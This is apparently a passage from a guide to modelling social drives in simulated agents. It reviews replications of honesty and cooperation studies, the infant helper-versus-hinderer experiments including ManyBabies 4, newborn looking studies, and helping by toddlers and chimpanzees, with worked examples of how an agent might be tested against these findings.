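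Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported in 2008 that thinking about morality makes people more honest. They asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read, then paid them for each number puzzle they said they had solved. Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles, a d of 0.48. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues organised a replication in 2018. In the main analysis, of 4,674 people in 19 laboratories, those who had recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 *more* puzzles, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.31.

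Lisa Shu and colleagues, including Mazar and Ariely, claimed in 2012 that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Their evidence was two laboratory experiments and a field experiment on the mileage that customers reported to a car insurer. In 2020, the same researchers and two others found no effect in five further experiments with 4,559 participants or in a preregistered direct replication with 1,235. The following year, the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance experiment contained fabricated data, and the journal retracted the paper. A simulation matched to those mileage figures would have reproduced the fabricated data instead of real customers' behaviour.

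### What a failed replication means for a simulation

A designer who adjusts an agent until hurry raises its contributions by 8.6 points has fitted the drive to noise, because the agent then matches the original time-pressure data but contradicts the much larger replication. If the adjusted parameter also controls other behaviour, such as how the agent weighs a partner's distress, the adjustment may distort that behaviour too. A good drive specification should therefore not be marked down for failing to produce the original effect.

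A precise null result can still be useful as reference data. The replication makes it unlikely that hurrying students changes their average contribution by more than about 3 points in either direction. An agent whose contributions rise by 8 points when it has less time to plan therefore behaves unlike those students. But an agent that never contributes also passes this test, so the null result can reveal a bad model without supporting any particular drive.

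*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* points out that researchers can misinterpret an effect even when it replicates, because the original study and the replication may share the same faulty measure.

### When to believe that a null result is misleading

Researchers often respond to a failed replication of their work by saying that the replicators tested different people or used too weak a treatment. Either can happen, and the explanation is credible when it leads to a prediction that new data could contradict but instead confirm.

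Multi-laboratory projects give a quick check on whether an effect depends on the population, because such an effect should appear in some laboratories and not others. In the time-pressure replication, the results ranged from −9.36 to 7.87 points, but chance alone would produce about that much variation in samples of that size. So there is little reason to think that time pressure increases cooperation among students in only some of those 12 countries.

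The complaint about weak treatment was more plausible, because two-thirds of the hurried players had missed the deadline. In *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018), Isler, Maule and Starmer let players practise with the controls and withheld extra earnings from anyone who broke the time limit. About 90% then complied. With short instructions close to the original ones, hurried players contributed 7.44 points more, with an interval from −0.22 to 15.10. This estimate was close to the original 8.6 and supported the reply.

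*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021) later reported two preregistered studies with 3,653 people, which did not find that time pressure increased cooperation. A 10-second limit, which 93.6% of hurried players met, had no effect on contributions. A stricter 5-second limit should have made a real effect easier to see, but hurried players cooperated slightly less overall, contributing 6.20 tokens out of 10 against 6.50 for delayed players. In the standard game, the averages did not differ.

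The reply succeeded for oxytocin because the researchers named a subgroup, recruited it and found the predicted difference. They narrowed their claim to men with low trust and did not re-establish the general effect. No one has tested Nettle's defence of the coffee-room study in the conditions he has in mind, so for now a designer should not build an agent around that study.

The table sorts the effects by how far a designer can rely on them.

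| Effect | Verdict | What to use in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Real observers increase generosity | Usable | A d of up to about 0.28, with watchers who cannot repay |
| Oxytocin increases trust in low-trusting men | Doubtful | About 15% more money sent, in anonymous games only; no clear link to either drive |
| Moral licensing | Doubtful | A d between about 0 and 0.18; possibly larger if others saw the first good deed |
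| Appeals to emotion increase cooperation | Doubtful | Nothing yet, since participants may be guessing what the experimenter wants |
| Pictures of eyes reduce antisocial behaviour | Doubtful | Nothing for Approval Reward, since fear of punishment could explain it |
| Oxytocin increases trust in general | Rejected | No effect |
| Time pressure increases cooperation | Rejected | A difference between −2.60 and 1.86 points, as a check on the agent |
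| Pictures of eyes increase generosity | Rejected | No effect |
| Moral reminders reduce cheating | Rejected | No effect |
| Signing first increases honesty | Rejected | No effect; ignore the retracted data |

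## Infant reactions to helpers and hinderers

Infants have had only months to learn, compared with decades for adults. If they prefer a stranger who helps someone else to one who gets in the way, that preference is therefore more likely than an adult's to come from an innate drive. Psychologists reported such a preference in 2007, and dozens of studies followed. A much larger replication then found no such preference, so the designer of a simulated agent first has to decide whether there is an effect to reproduce.

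### The hill experiment

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, staged a short puppet show for infants aged 6 and 10 months. The main character, the Climber, was a wooden circle with large plastic eyes. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the staging. The Climber moves easily up a gentle slope, then twice tries a steeper one and falls back. Its eyes point uphill throughout, and it slows on the way up and speeds up on the way down, as if struggling against gravity. On the third attempt, a Helper sometimes comes from below and bumps the Climber to the top, where it bounces up and down. At other times, a Hinderer comes from above and bumps the Climber back, and it rolls end over end to the bottom. The Helper was a blue square for some infants and a yellow triangle for others.

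Each infant watched the two events in alternation until it lost interest, a process called *habituation*. An experimenter then held out the Helper and the Hinderer and noted which one the infant reached for. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper. If infants chose at random, the probability of all 12 choosing the Helper would be 1 in 4,096, and that of at least 14 out of 16 doing so about 1 in 480.

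Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom tested whether the infants had simply liked things that go up. They showed other infants a red block that had no eyes and never moved by itself. One character pushed the block up the hill and another pushed it down. These infants chose the two pushers equally often.

Sympathy Reward could explain the original result. An infant might feel slightly better when the Climber succeeds and slightly worse when it fails, and so come to like the character present at the success and dislike the one present at the failure. Approval Reward has no obvious role, because neither character pays attention to the infant. A reliable preference would therefore be evidence for something like Sympathy Reward, provided that a null agent did not show it too. The absence of a preference would be weaker evidence against it, because Byrnes expects compassion to develop late and his account does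 not require a six-month-old to care about a wooden character.

### The bouncing objection

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, pointed out that the Climber bounced only after the Helper had pushed it. Infants might enjoy the bouncing and reach for whichever character they associate with it. Scarf and colleagues made their own version of the show and varied when the Climber bounced, with 16 ten-month-olds in each condition. When the Climber bounced at the top of the hill, 12 infants chose the Helper. When it bounced at the bottom, after the Hinderer's push, 12 chose the Hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the infants split 8 to 8. In a smaller experiment without any bouncing, 7 of 8 infants preferred a neutral character to the Helper. Scarf and colleagues attributed this to a dislike of seeing the Helper collide with the Climber.

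Hamlin replied that this version of the show obscured the Climber's goal. The Climber's loose pupils dropped on the slope, so it seemed to look downhill. It moved at a steady, fast speed in both directions, and it kept rising between the Helper's bumps as if it could manage alone. Hamlin showed both teams' videos to new infants aged 6 to 11 months. With the original video, 20 of 24 chose the Helper. With the video from Scarf's team, only 9 of 24 did, even though the Climber bounced at the top in both. Hamlin then made new videos to separate the effects of gaze and bouncing. In one, the Climber looked uphill but never bounced. In the other, it bounced but had loose pupils. The infants' choices again favoured the social explanation.

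A liking for bouncing cannot explain why only 9 of 24 infants chose the Helper. But 12 of 16 infants in Scarf's laboratory had chosen the Helper in what was supposed to be the same show. The two laboratories therefore disagree about how that show affects infants' choices, and neither tested enough infants to resolve the disagreement.

The objection also matters less for Sympathy Reward than for the idea that infants make moral judgments. Hamlin describes the bouncing as looking like happiness at reaching the top. An observer who finds another's pleasure rewarding, and takes bouncing as a sign of it, should like whoever was around when the Climber bounced, even the Hinderer. Scarf's results therefore fit a crude sympathy drive as well as a plain liking for bouncing.

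### What small samples can detect

Margoni and Surian (2018), in *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, pooled 61 results from 26 published and unpublished studies. Children aged 4 to 32 months chose between a kind character and an unkind one, usually by reaching for one and occasionally by giving one something. On average, 68% chose the kind character. They found signs that disappointing results were missing from the literature, and adjusting for this lowered the estimate to 64% (interval 60% to 69%). Before that adjustment, the average was 63% for scenes of helping and hindering and 77% for scenes of giving and taking. The 30 results from Hamlin's group averaged 71%, compared with 64% for the rest.

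Of the 61 results, 24 came from groups of 16 infants. In a group of that size, a preference is statistically significant in a one-tailed test if at least 12 infants choose the kind character, and exactly 12 did in eight of the 24 groups. If the true rate were 71%, chance would produce about five such groups. Eight is not very surprising in itself, but the 24 results as a whole differed clearly from the pattern that chance would produce, and Margoni and Surian suspected that other results had gone unpublished.

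Sixteen infants are far too few to detect a preference of 64%. With n infants, the standard error of a percentage near 50% is √(0.25/n). A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, needs that difference to be about 2.8 standard errors wide (1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the 80% chance). The difference between 64% and 50% is 0.14, so

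0.14 = 2.8 × √(0.25/n)

which gives n = 100. With 16 infants and a true rate of 64%, the probability that at least 12 choose the Helper is only 26%. Every group that reaches 12 shows a preference of at least 75%, so a journal that published only significant results would exaggerate the effect every time.

The true rate may be even lower. In *Prosocial evaluation* (2024), Alvin Tan added newer studies to Margoni and Surian's data and estimated that 58% of infants choose the kind character by hand, with an interval from 56% to 61%. Tan calculated that a study would need 224 infants to detect an effect of that size. The two-sided formula above gives about 306.

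### The ManyBabies replication

ManyBabies is a network of laboratories that repeat well-known infant experiments together. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports ManyBabies 4, the network's preregistered test of the hill experiment. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and analyzed data from 567 of them. Some infants watched standard videos of a Climber with a Helper and a Hinderer. Others watched a nonsocial version, in which one character pushed an inanimate object up and another pushed it down.

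In the social version, 49.34% of infants chose the Helper. In the nonsocial version, 55.85% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50%, and the two figures did not differ significantly from each other.

Lucca and colleagues' *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) withdraws the original article's claim that infants who had fully habituated were more likely to choose the Helper or the upward pusher. Defenders of the 2007 result could have used that claim to argue that the other infants had not watched for long enough. The reported figure applied only to the nonsocial version, in which no character helps another. Across both versions, the effect of habituation was small and compatible with zero. The correction leaves the main percentages and the conclusions unchanged.

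To put an interval around 49.34%, we need the size of the social group. Only two ways of splitting the 567 infants produce both 49.34% and 55.85%. Either 302 infants saw the social version and 265 the nonsocial one, or the numbers were 379 and 188. The sentence that Lucca and colleagues corrected gives two more percentages, 53.29% for infants who habituated and 49.21% for those who did not. If those figures cover all 567 infants, only the first split gives whole numbers of infants. So the social group probably contained 302 infants, of whom 149 chose the Helper.

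The standard error is then √(0.4934 × 0.5066 / 302), or 2.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 43.7% to 55.0%. This excludes both 64% and Tan's 58%. With 379 infants the interval would be 44.3% to 54.4%, so the conclusion does not depend on which division is right. These intervals treat the infants as independent and ignore any differences between laboratories.

A preference for upward motion could raise both percentages, so comparing the two versions is more informative about a social drive than either percentage alone. Infants chose the Helper 6.5 percentage points less often than they chose the upward pusher, with an interval from 14.7 points less to 1.7 points more. If watching a Climber get what it wants makes infants like the Helper, the effect in these videos was probably tiny.

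### Explanations for the null result

Michael Frank, a psychologist who took part in the project, discusses possible explanations in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The early results may have been false positives, or something other than helping may have produced them. Alternatively, infants may prefer helpers but not in these particular videos, which some people thought moved too fast. Frank notes that the project tested many infants but only one set of videos, and that in other multi-laboratory projects the procedure has mattered more than the population. He wants to keep both explanations open, but he finds the second discouraging too, because it would mean that many experts working together could not work out how to produce the effect reliably.

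The use of video is another possible explanation. Tan found larger effects in studies with live puppet shows than in studies with films. *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, an update of Margoni and Surian's work, also found that the size of the preference depended on whether infants saw a live show or a film. But Hamlin used a television in 2015, and 20 of 24 infants still chose the Helper.

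Smaller replications have failed too. In 2015, Salvadori and colleagues used the same stimuli and procedure as an earlier study from Hamlin's laboratory and found no preference for helpers in nine-month-olds. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the hill experiment with older infants and did not reproduce the original finding.

The updated meta-analysis, however, combines 181 effect sizes from 4,036 infants and again estimates 64% (interval 61% to 68%). It covers both reaching and looking, and includes scenes other than the hill, so it doesn't directly contradict ManyBabies. It detected no publication bias but found smaller effects in larger samples. Selective reporting would produce that pattern, but there may also be innocent reasons for it, such as large projects using films.

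The order of preference used for adult effects puts the preregistered multi-laboratory result first. A designer who films a hill scene for an agent should therefore expect infants to show no preference, and should not strengthen a drive just to make the agent prefer the Helper. Scenes of giving and taking might reveal a moderate preference, since they produced larger effects than scenes of helping and hindering in both Margoni and Surian's analysis and Tan's. However, no project comparable in size to the multi-laboratory one has tested them.

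### Newborns

In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania. Newborns cannot reach for a puppet, so the researchers played two silent animations side by side and measured how long each baby looked at each one. The characters were plain grey balls without faces.

In the first experiment, one ball either approached another or moved towards it and backed away. The second experiment showed a simplified hill. A ball made two short attempts to go up, and another ball then pushed the first ball to the top or to the bottom. In the nonsocial versions, the ball being approached or pushed never moved by itself. The third experiment was a preregistered repeat of the social version of the hill experiment. Each group contained 18 newborns.

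| Experiment | Version | Seconds looking at approach or helping | Seconds looking at avoidance or hindering | Newborns looking longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Social | 44.5 | 25.1 | 14 of 18 |
| Approach | Nonsocial | 30.6 | 30.8 | 8 of 18 |
| Hill | Social | 45.6 | 30.1 | 14 of 18 |
| Hill | Nonsocial | 31.6 | 37.5 | 6 of 18 |
| Hill, repeated | Social | 45.2 | 28.2 | 14 of 18 |

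Newborns have had little chance to learn what helping looks like, so if the result holds, it is better evidence of something innate than any of the reaching studies. The repeat is encouraging, but the same team ran all three experiments at one hospital and lost access to newborns before it could repeat the nonsocial version.

It is also unclear what the babies were responding to. The first ball tries to go up in both animations, then goes up in the helping one and down in the hindering one. A baby who likes to watch movement continue in one direction would therefore look longer at helping. The nonsocial version cannot rule this out, because the ball in it never tries to move and so sets no direction to continue. Geraci and colleagues accept that the newborns may have preferred characters that move in line with each other, rather than kindness. They also found, without having predicted it,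 that newborns looked longer at the downward push in the first minute of the nonsocial hill (22.8 seconds against 12.9), which suggests that the motions were not neutral to begin with.

For a drive specification, this evidence supports at most an innate tendency to look at certain patterns of motion. This tendency could be one of the crude signals from which Byrnes expects compassion to develop. The evidence does not show that babies find anything about the helping ball rewarding, or that they feel better when the other ball reaches the top.

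### From reaching to approaching

A simulated agent has no arms to reach with, but it can move towards one character or the other. The translation has five steps.

1. Let the agent watch Helper and Hinderer events that it cannot influence and from which it gains nothing itself.
2. Decide when to stop. Hamlin stopped when an infant's looking over three consecutive events had fallen to less than half of its looking over the first three, or after 14 events. Infants took about nine events on average, so nine is a reasonable number for an agent without a gaze to measure.
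3. Put the agent midway between the Helper and the Hinderer, both motionless, and let it move. Neither gives it food or any other reward.
4. Record which one it touches first, and count the runs in which it touches neither. Studies usually exclude infants who make no clear choice. Tan found no sign that this had biased the results, but an indifferent agent might wander off very often, and dropping those runs would hide its indifference.
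5. Swap the shapes, colours, sides and order of events between runs. Each infant made one choice, so the comparable sample is many separately trained agents, not many choices by one agent.

Watching teaches nothing to an agent that learns only from the consequences of its own actions. The agent also needs some way to attach value to the characters it sees. A simple rule updates the value V of a character each time it appears:

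V ← V + α(r − V)

where r is the reward the observer feels during the event and α is a learning rate. Suppose that the Climber's distress falls by 1 when it reaches the top and rises by 1 when it ends up at the bottom, and that the observer has a Sympathy Reward with weight w = 0.5. Then r is +0.5 with the Helper and −0.5 with the Hinderer. If α is 0.3 and the observer sees each event four times, the Helper's value rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 0.38, and the Hinderer's falls to −0.38. The difference is 0.76. A common rule for turning values into choices is

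P(Helper) = 1 / (1 + exp(−difference / τ))

where a larger τ makes choices more random.

With the drive held constant and τ at 0.3, the agent chooses the Helper 93% of the time, matching the 26 out of 28 infants in 2007. Raising τ to 1.32 lowers this to 64%, as in the meta-analyses, and raising it to 10 lowers it to 52%, which is inside the ManyBabies interval. Doubling w and τ together leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so a designer cannot determine how strong the drive should be from the percentage of infants who choose the Helper.

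### Control conditions and perceptual shortcuts

The pattern of choices across several conditions is harder to fit by adjusting τ. The table compares an agent with Sympathy Reward to two agents that have only a perceptual taste, one for bouncing and one for upward motion. The Sympathy Reward agent in this example judges the Climber's feelings by whether it gets where it was trying to go. A null agent with no tastes would show no preference in any row.

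| Scene | Sympathy Reward | Likes bouncing | Likes upward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber tries to go up and bounces at the top | Upward pusher | Upward pusher | Upward pusher |
| Climber tries to go up and never bounces | Upward pusher | No preference | Upward pusher |
| Climber tries to go up but bounces at the bottom | Upward pusher | Downward pusher | Upward pusher |
| Inert block, no bouncing | No preference | No preference | Upward pusher |
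| Climber tries to go down and never bounces | Downward pusher | No preference | Upward pusher |

The first row is the original show, in which all three agents behave alike. In the last row, all three behave differently in a single scene, because pushing the Climber down now helps it. A designer whose Sympathy Reward agent treats bouncing as pleasure needs to change the third row before running the test.

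An agent can also learn shortcuts that nobody thought to list. For example, the Helper always enters from the bottom of the hill and the Hinderer from the top, so an agent trained on thousands of hills might learn to prefer whatever enters from below. Researchers have also shown infants other helping scenes, including one where a character cannot open a box and one where a character drops a ball and wants it back. Training on some of these scenes and testing on another is a good check, since a shortcut that works on the hill probably fails on the box. It also partly addresses Frank's worry about relying on a single set of videos.

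The agent's earlier experience is harder to match. Six-month-old infants have watched people reach for things all their lives, so an agent needs some practice at recognising goals before it can see a Climber as trying to do anything. That practice should not include characters who help others and are also generous to the agent, because even a null agent can then learn that helpers are worth approaching. Infants may have learned this from their parents, so it is worth deliberately training some null agents with generous helpers to find out how much of a preference this training can produce. A comparison with five-day-old babies calls for almost no social training, so whatever the agent detects in the animations must be part of the drive specification itself.

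### What a long look means

Looking time is harder to translate than reaching because researchers interpret it as either preference or surprise. In a 2010 study that Scarf and colleagues describe, three-month-olds saw the Helper and Hinderer together and looked at the Helper for 13.12 seconds and the Hinderer for 6.22. The experimenters concluded that the infants preferred the Helper. In *The Development of Infants’ Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015) showed 12-month-olds a circle approaching either the character that had helped it or the one that had hindered it. The infants looked longer when it approached the hinderer, which Lee and colleagues interpreted as surprise. When the helper had tried but failed to help, looking times were about equal.

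A *linking hypothesis* is the assumption that connects a response, such as looking, to a mental state. Each of these studies needs its own, and using the wrong one would reverse the conclusion. For example, if looking longer always meant liking, the infants in Lee's study would have liked seeing the circle go to its enemy.

A 2023 model by Anjie Cao, Gal Raz, Rebecca Saxe and Michael Frank makes one linking hypothesis precise. An observer takes in a scene through a series of noisy glimpses, and after each glimpse it estimates how much it would learn from another. The probability of looking away is

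P(look away) = A / (A + G)

where G is the expected information gain from another glimpse and A is a constant, the gain expected from looking elsewhere. Suppose A is 0.1. If a predictable scene offers a gain of 0.1 per glimpse, the observer looks away with probability 0.5 and takes two glimpses on average. If a surprising scene offers 0.4, the probability is 0.2 and the average is five. In the full model, G shrinks as the observer learns, so looking declines when the same scene repeats, as it does in habituation.

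The model contains no preferences, but a designer could add one by replacing G with G + R, where R is how rewarding the scene is to watch. The observer then also looks at a predictable scene, with G at 0.1 and R at 0.3, for five glimpses on average. A researcher cannot tell this observer from a surprised one by looking time alone. In an agent, the researcher can tell them apart by reading its predictions and reward directly, which is not possible with an infant.

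Infants can also show a preference without showing surprise. In the 2007 experiment, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants the Climber approaching either the Helper or the Hinderer. Ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the Hinderer. Six-month-olds did not, although all of them had reached for the Helper. On the usual interpretation, the younger infants preferred the Helper but had no expectation about which character the Climber would prefer, so an agent that matches infants on one measure may not match them on the other.

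### Benchmarks based on infant studies

Computer scientists have turned some looking-time studies into tests for machines. The best known is the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Kanishk Gandhi, Gala Stojnić, Brenden Lake and Moira Dillon published in 2021. Each test begins with eight short animations of a simple shape moving around a grid. In one task, the shape always goes to the same one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the model is shown two endings. In the first, the shape goes to the same object in its new place, and in the second, it goes to the other object, which is now in the old place. The model passes if its prediction error is larger for the second ending, which would surprise someone who understood the shape's goal. Other tasks test whether a model predicts that shapes will take efficient routes, or remove an obstacle before going to an object.

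In 2023, the same group reported results from 11-month-olds who watched animations from the benchmark. The infants expected the shapes to pursue objects rather than places, and to move efficiently. The neural networks the group tested did not capture those expectations. By then, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had written a program that did well on most of the tasks. The program, which has no social drive, assumes that each shape plans a route to a goal, and infers the goal from the shape's movements.

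None of those tasks involves helping. In 2024, Wenjie Li and colleagues, including Lake and Dillon, published another benchmark, covering agency, affiliation, belief and intention. In its helping task, which resembles Lee's experiment, the model has to predict where a character will go after receiving help from another.

A null agent could pass this task by learning that characters tend to return to those who helped them, without caring whether anyone gets up the hill. An agent with a strong Sympathy Reward could fail it by being bad at prediction. A designer can still use the task to check whether an agent recognises helping. An agent that doesn't will have no reason to prefer the Helper, whatever its drive. To test the drive, the designer has to let the agent choose for itself, which neither benchmark allows.

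## Spontaneous helping by toddlers and chimpanzees

By 18 months, most children can cross a room, pick something up and hand it to someone, so researchers can watch them help instead of inferring a preference from a reach or a look. Toddlers return things that strangers drop, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that younger infants prefer helpers. Psychologists disagree about why toddlers do it and whether chimpanzees share the motive.

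### The out-of-reach and obstacle tasks

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, presented 24 infants aged 18 months with ten situations in which an adult was failing to do something. In some, he reached unsuccessfully for an object, such as a marker he had dropped. In others, an obstacle blocked him, such as closed cabinet doors that he bumped into with his arms full of magazines. He also got wrong results (a book slipped off the stack he was building) and used wrong means (he reached for a spoon through a small hole in a box, unaware of a flap in its side).

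Each task had a control version in which the same thing happened but caused no problem, such as the adult throwing the marker down on purpose. An infant who simply liked fetching things would fetch it in both versions. Each infant saw five tasks in the problem version and the other five in the control version, so every comparison was between two separate groups of 12 infants. In the problem version, the adult looked only at the object for 10 seconds, then also at the infant, and after 20 seconds said something like "My marker!" He never thanked or rewarded the infant.

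In six of the ten tasks, including at least one of each kind, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often than in the control version. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helpful acts came in the first 10 seconds, before the adult had looked at the infant. The other four tasks showed no significant difference, though a comparison between groups of 12 could easily miss a moderate one.

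Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees that humans had raised, with a familiar caretaker in the adult's role. Each chimpanzee had 13 chances to hand over an object while the caretaker was reaching for it, and 13 while she was not. The three chimpanzees handed it over 5, 10 and 9 times when she was reaching, and 0, 3 and 0 times when she was not. They did not reliably help in tasks involving obstacles, wrong results or wrong means, perhaps because an outstretched arm makes a goal much easier to recognise. People had previously rewarded these chimpanzees for handing over objects they were already holding, but not for fetching things.

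### Larger experiments with chimpanzees

Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees with a human they hardly knew, and 36 infants with an unfamiliar adult. A second experimenter took a stick (or a pen, for the infants) from this person and left it where only the subject could get it. The person then either reached for the object or just looked at it, and either offered a reward (banana for the chimpanzees, a toy for the infants) or did not. Both species helped more when the person reached, and the reward made no difference.

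When the experimenter reached, 16 of 18 infants and 12 of 18 chimpanzees helped at least once. The 95% intervals are about 65% to 99% and 41% to 87%, so these numbers don't show that chimpanzees help less. But the chimpanzees were slower. Infants gave 77% of their help in the first 30 seconds, before the experimenter called their name, and chimpanzees gave 47%.

A second experiment made helping harder. The 18 chimpanzees and 22 infants who had helped before now had to climb to a raceway 2.5 metres up or get past obstacles. They kept helping, but they handed over the object about as often when the experimenter was not reaching for it. Warneken and colleagues suggest that they had learned in the first experiment that the experimenter wanted it. That may be so, but a habit of fetching the object would produce the same result.

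In the third experiment, nine chimpanzees could help another chimpanzee by releasing a chain that held a door shut. When food was behind that door, they released the chain in 67% of the first two trials and 89% of the last two. When the food was behind a different door, which neither animal could open, the rate fell from 56% in the first two trials to 39% in the last two. The overall difference between the two conditions had a one-tailed p-value of 0.025, which corresponds to the usual threshold of 0.05 in a two-sided test.

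### Rewards, pupils and smiles

People who are paid for something they enjoy sometimes lose interest once the pay stops. Psychologists call this the *overjustification effect* and take it as a sign that the activity was rewarding in itself. Warneken and Tomasello looked for it in 36 children in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008). Each child first helped an adult five times by returning dropped objects. The adult gave some children a toy cube each time, praised others, and did not respond to the rest. In nine more trials, the adult did not respond to any of the children, and helping meant leaving an attractive toy. The children who had received no response earlier helped in 89% of these trials, the praised children in 81%, and those who had received cubes in 53%.

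Each group had only 12 children, and the sample left out ten others who never helped or helped fewer than five times. *Extrinsic rewards diminish costly sharing in 3-year-olds* (2016) reports a similar effect on sharing, which makes the finding more credible.

An agent with a simple Sympathy Reward would not reproduce the drop in children's helping after the rewards stop. Suppose its drive makes helping worth 0.5 and each cube adds another 0.5. With the learning rule used for the hill scenes and a learning rate of 0.3, five rewarded acts raise the learned value of helping to about 0.92. Once the cubes stop, the value falls back towards 0.5 but never below it, so the agent would help at least as much as one that never got a cube. The drop in children must come from something else, such as disappointment or a changed idea of why they are helping. An agent that doesn't show the drop may therefore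 have the right drive but learn differently from children.

Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, tried to measure the motive more directly, using pupil size. Pupils widen when the sympathetic nervous system raises bodily arousal, which can happen without any feeling of sympathy. The researchers showed 36 two-year-olds a man who dropped a can or a crayon and reached for it. Parents then carried the children to where the man was sitting. A third of the children were free to help. Parents held the others back, and either a second adult helped the man or nobody did.

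If nobody had helped, the children's pupils were on average 11% wider after the episode than before it, but only 4% wider if either the child or the other adult had helped. Hepach and colleagues argue that children who wanted credit for helping would have stayed aroused when somebody else helped. Sympathy Reward predicts the result they found, because the man's trouble ends no matter who returns the can. But pupils widen in response to both pleasant and unpleasant events, so pupil width cannot show whether the children felt relief.

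Facial expressions are more informative about pleasure. *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* replicates and extends an earlier experiment, this time with 134 children aged 16 to 23 months. The children gave treats to a puppet and, in a new condition, gave themselves a treat when told to. They looked happier when giving to the puppet, so their pleasure didn't come only from doing as they were told. However, if the puppet seemed pleased with them, their pleasure could have come from Approval Reward as easily as from Sympathy Reward.

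### Other reasons to pick things up

A child might return a crayon without caring how its owner feels. *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation* (Pletti, Scheel and Paulus, 2017) discusses three other motives. The child may enjoy doing things with adults, may have taken on the adult's goal (*goal contagion*), or may want things back where they belong. All three are compatible with the 2012 pupil results.

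The man never finished his tower or drawing, even after he got the object back, which narrows the second possibility. Children who wanted to see him finish should have stayed aroused in every condition, but children who only wanted him to reach the object would have calmed down once he had it. Hepach and colleagues also point to earlier work in which toddlers were more likely to help people they felt concern for. Goal contagion alone doesn't explain this selectivity.

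*Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016) addressed the third possibility. Children's arousal rose when they saw one adult respond wrongly to another's need, but not in a version without a social element. A wish for order does not easily explain this difference. Another experiment in the same paper gives the sceptics more support. Children with wider pupils acted faster, but Pletti and colleagues point out that this was equally true of those who first picked up an object the adult did not need. Many kept collecting objects after the adult had everything necessary, which looks more like a game than helping.

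In another 2016 study, Hepach's team led two- and three-year-olds to believe they had spilled water on an experimenter's toy playground. The children's pupils stayed wider if another adult handed over the towel before they could. Concern for the experimenter would not depend on who handed over the towel. The researchers attribute the arousal to guilt, but Approval Reward could also explain it, because a child who has caused damage may also want to regain the experimenter's good opinion. Toddlers may well have both drives, with approval mattering more when they are to blame. Pletti and colleagues note that nobody had directly replicated any of these pupil results.

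Play is a serious alternative explanation for helping by the youngest children. In *From Interest to Obligation*, Dahl and Paulus cite work by Waugh and Brownell in which one-year-olds often played instead of helping, even in simple tasks. Dahl and Paulus think that early helping grows out of an interest in other people and only gradually turns into the altruism of older children.

### How much children learn from other people

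Parents involve children in chores long before the children's help is useful. To test whether encouragement matters, Audun Dahl's team encouraged some infants, but not others, to help someone who had dropped something. According to Science News' *How to help your toddler be helpful (with caveats)*, encouragement doubled helping at 12 to 15 months, and the encouraged infants kept helping more after it stopped. Encouragement made no difference at 15 to 18 months.

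In *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children* (2013), Warneken and Tomasello tested 24-month-olds whose parents urged them to help, watched silently or left the room. The children helped equally often in all three conditions, so two-year-olds probably don't help just to please a watching parent. This does not contradict Dahl's result, because encouragement may matter most when children are starting to help. The adult who needed the object was also present throughout, so the children could still have been seeking that adult's approval. Better evidence against Approval Reward comes from work that *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) summarises, in which children of about two helped someone who was facing away and did not know that anything was wrong.

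A brief game can also change how much children help. Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck noticed that experimenters usually play with toddlers before testing them. In their own study of 34 one- and two-year-olds, they rolled a ball back and forth with some of the children and played alongside the others with separate balls. As Medical Xpress' *Altruistic behavior may be governed more by relationships than instincts, psychologist finds* (2014) reports, the children who had shared a ball were three times as likely to pick up something the experimenter then dropped. Barragan thinks children learn from the game that this person will care for them in return. The game could equally have caused Byrnes's proposed circuit to classify the experimenter as a "friend", in which case the drive is innate and the game only activates it.

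*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* lists studies in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru in which infants helped without a request or reward, though rates differed between communities. Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Infants to Help*, tested 273 infants in rural Uganda, urban Uganda and the United Kingdom at 16 and 22 months. They also scored how insistently each mother asked her child to put objects in a box, from 0 to 3. Each extra point was associated with about 48% higher odds that the infant would spontaneously return an object to an experimenter. After adjusting for insistence, the odds were still about 3.7 times as high in rural Uganda as in the UK.

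*Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK* (Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall, Holden and colleagues, 2025) compared infants from the same Ugandan district with infants in York. According to Vreden and colleagues, the Ugandan infants again helped more often and sooner. Over 85% of their mothers expected an 18-month-old to help, compared with 35% of the English mothers.

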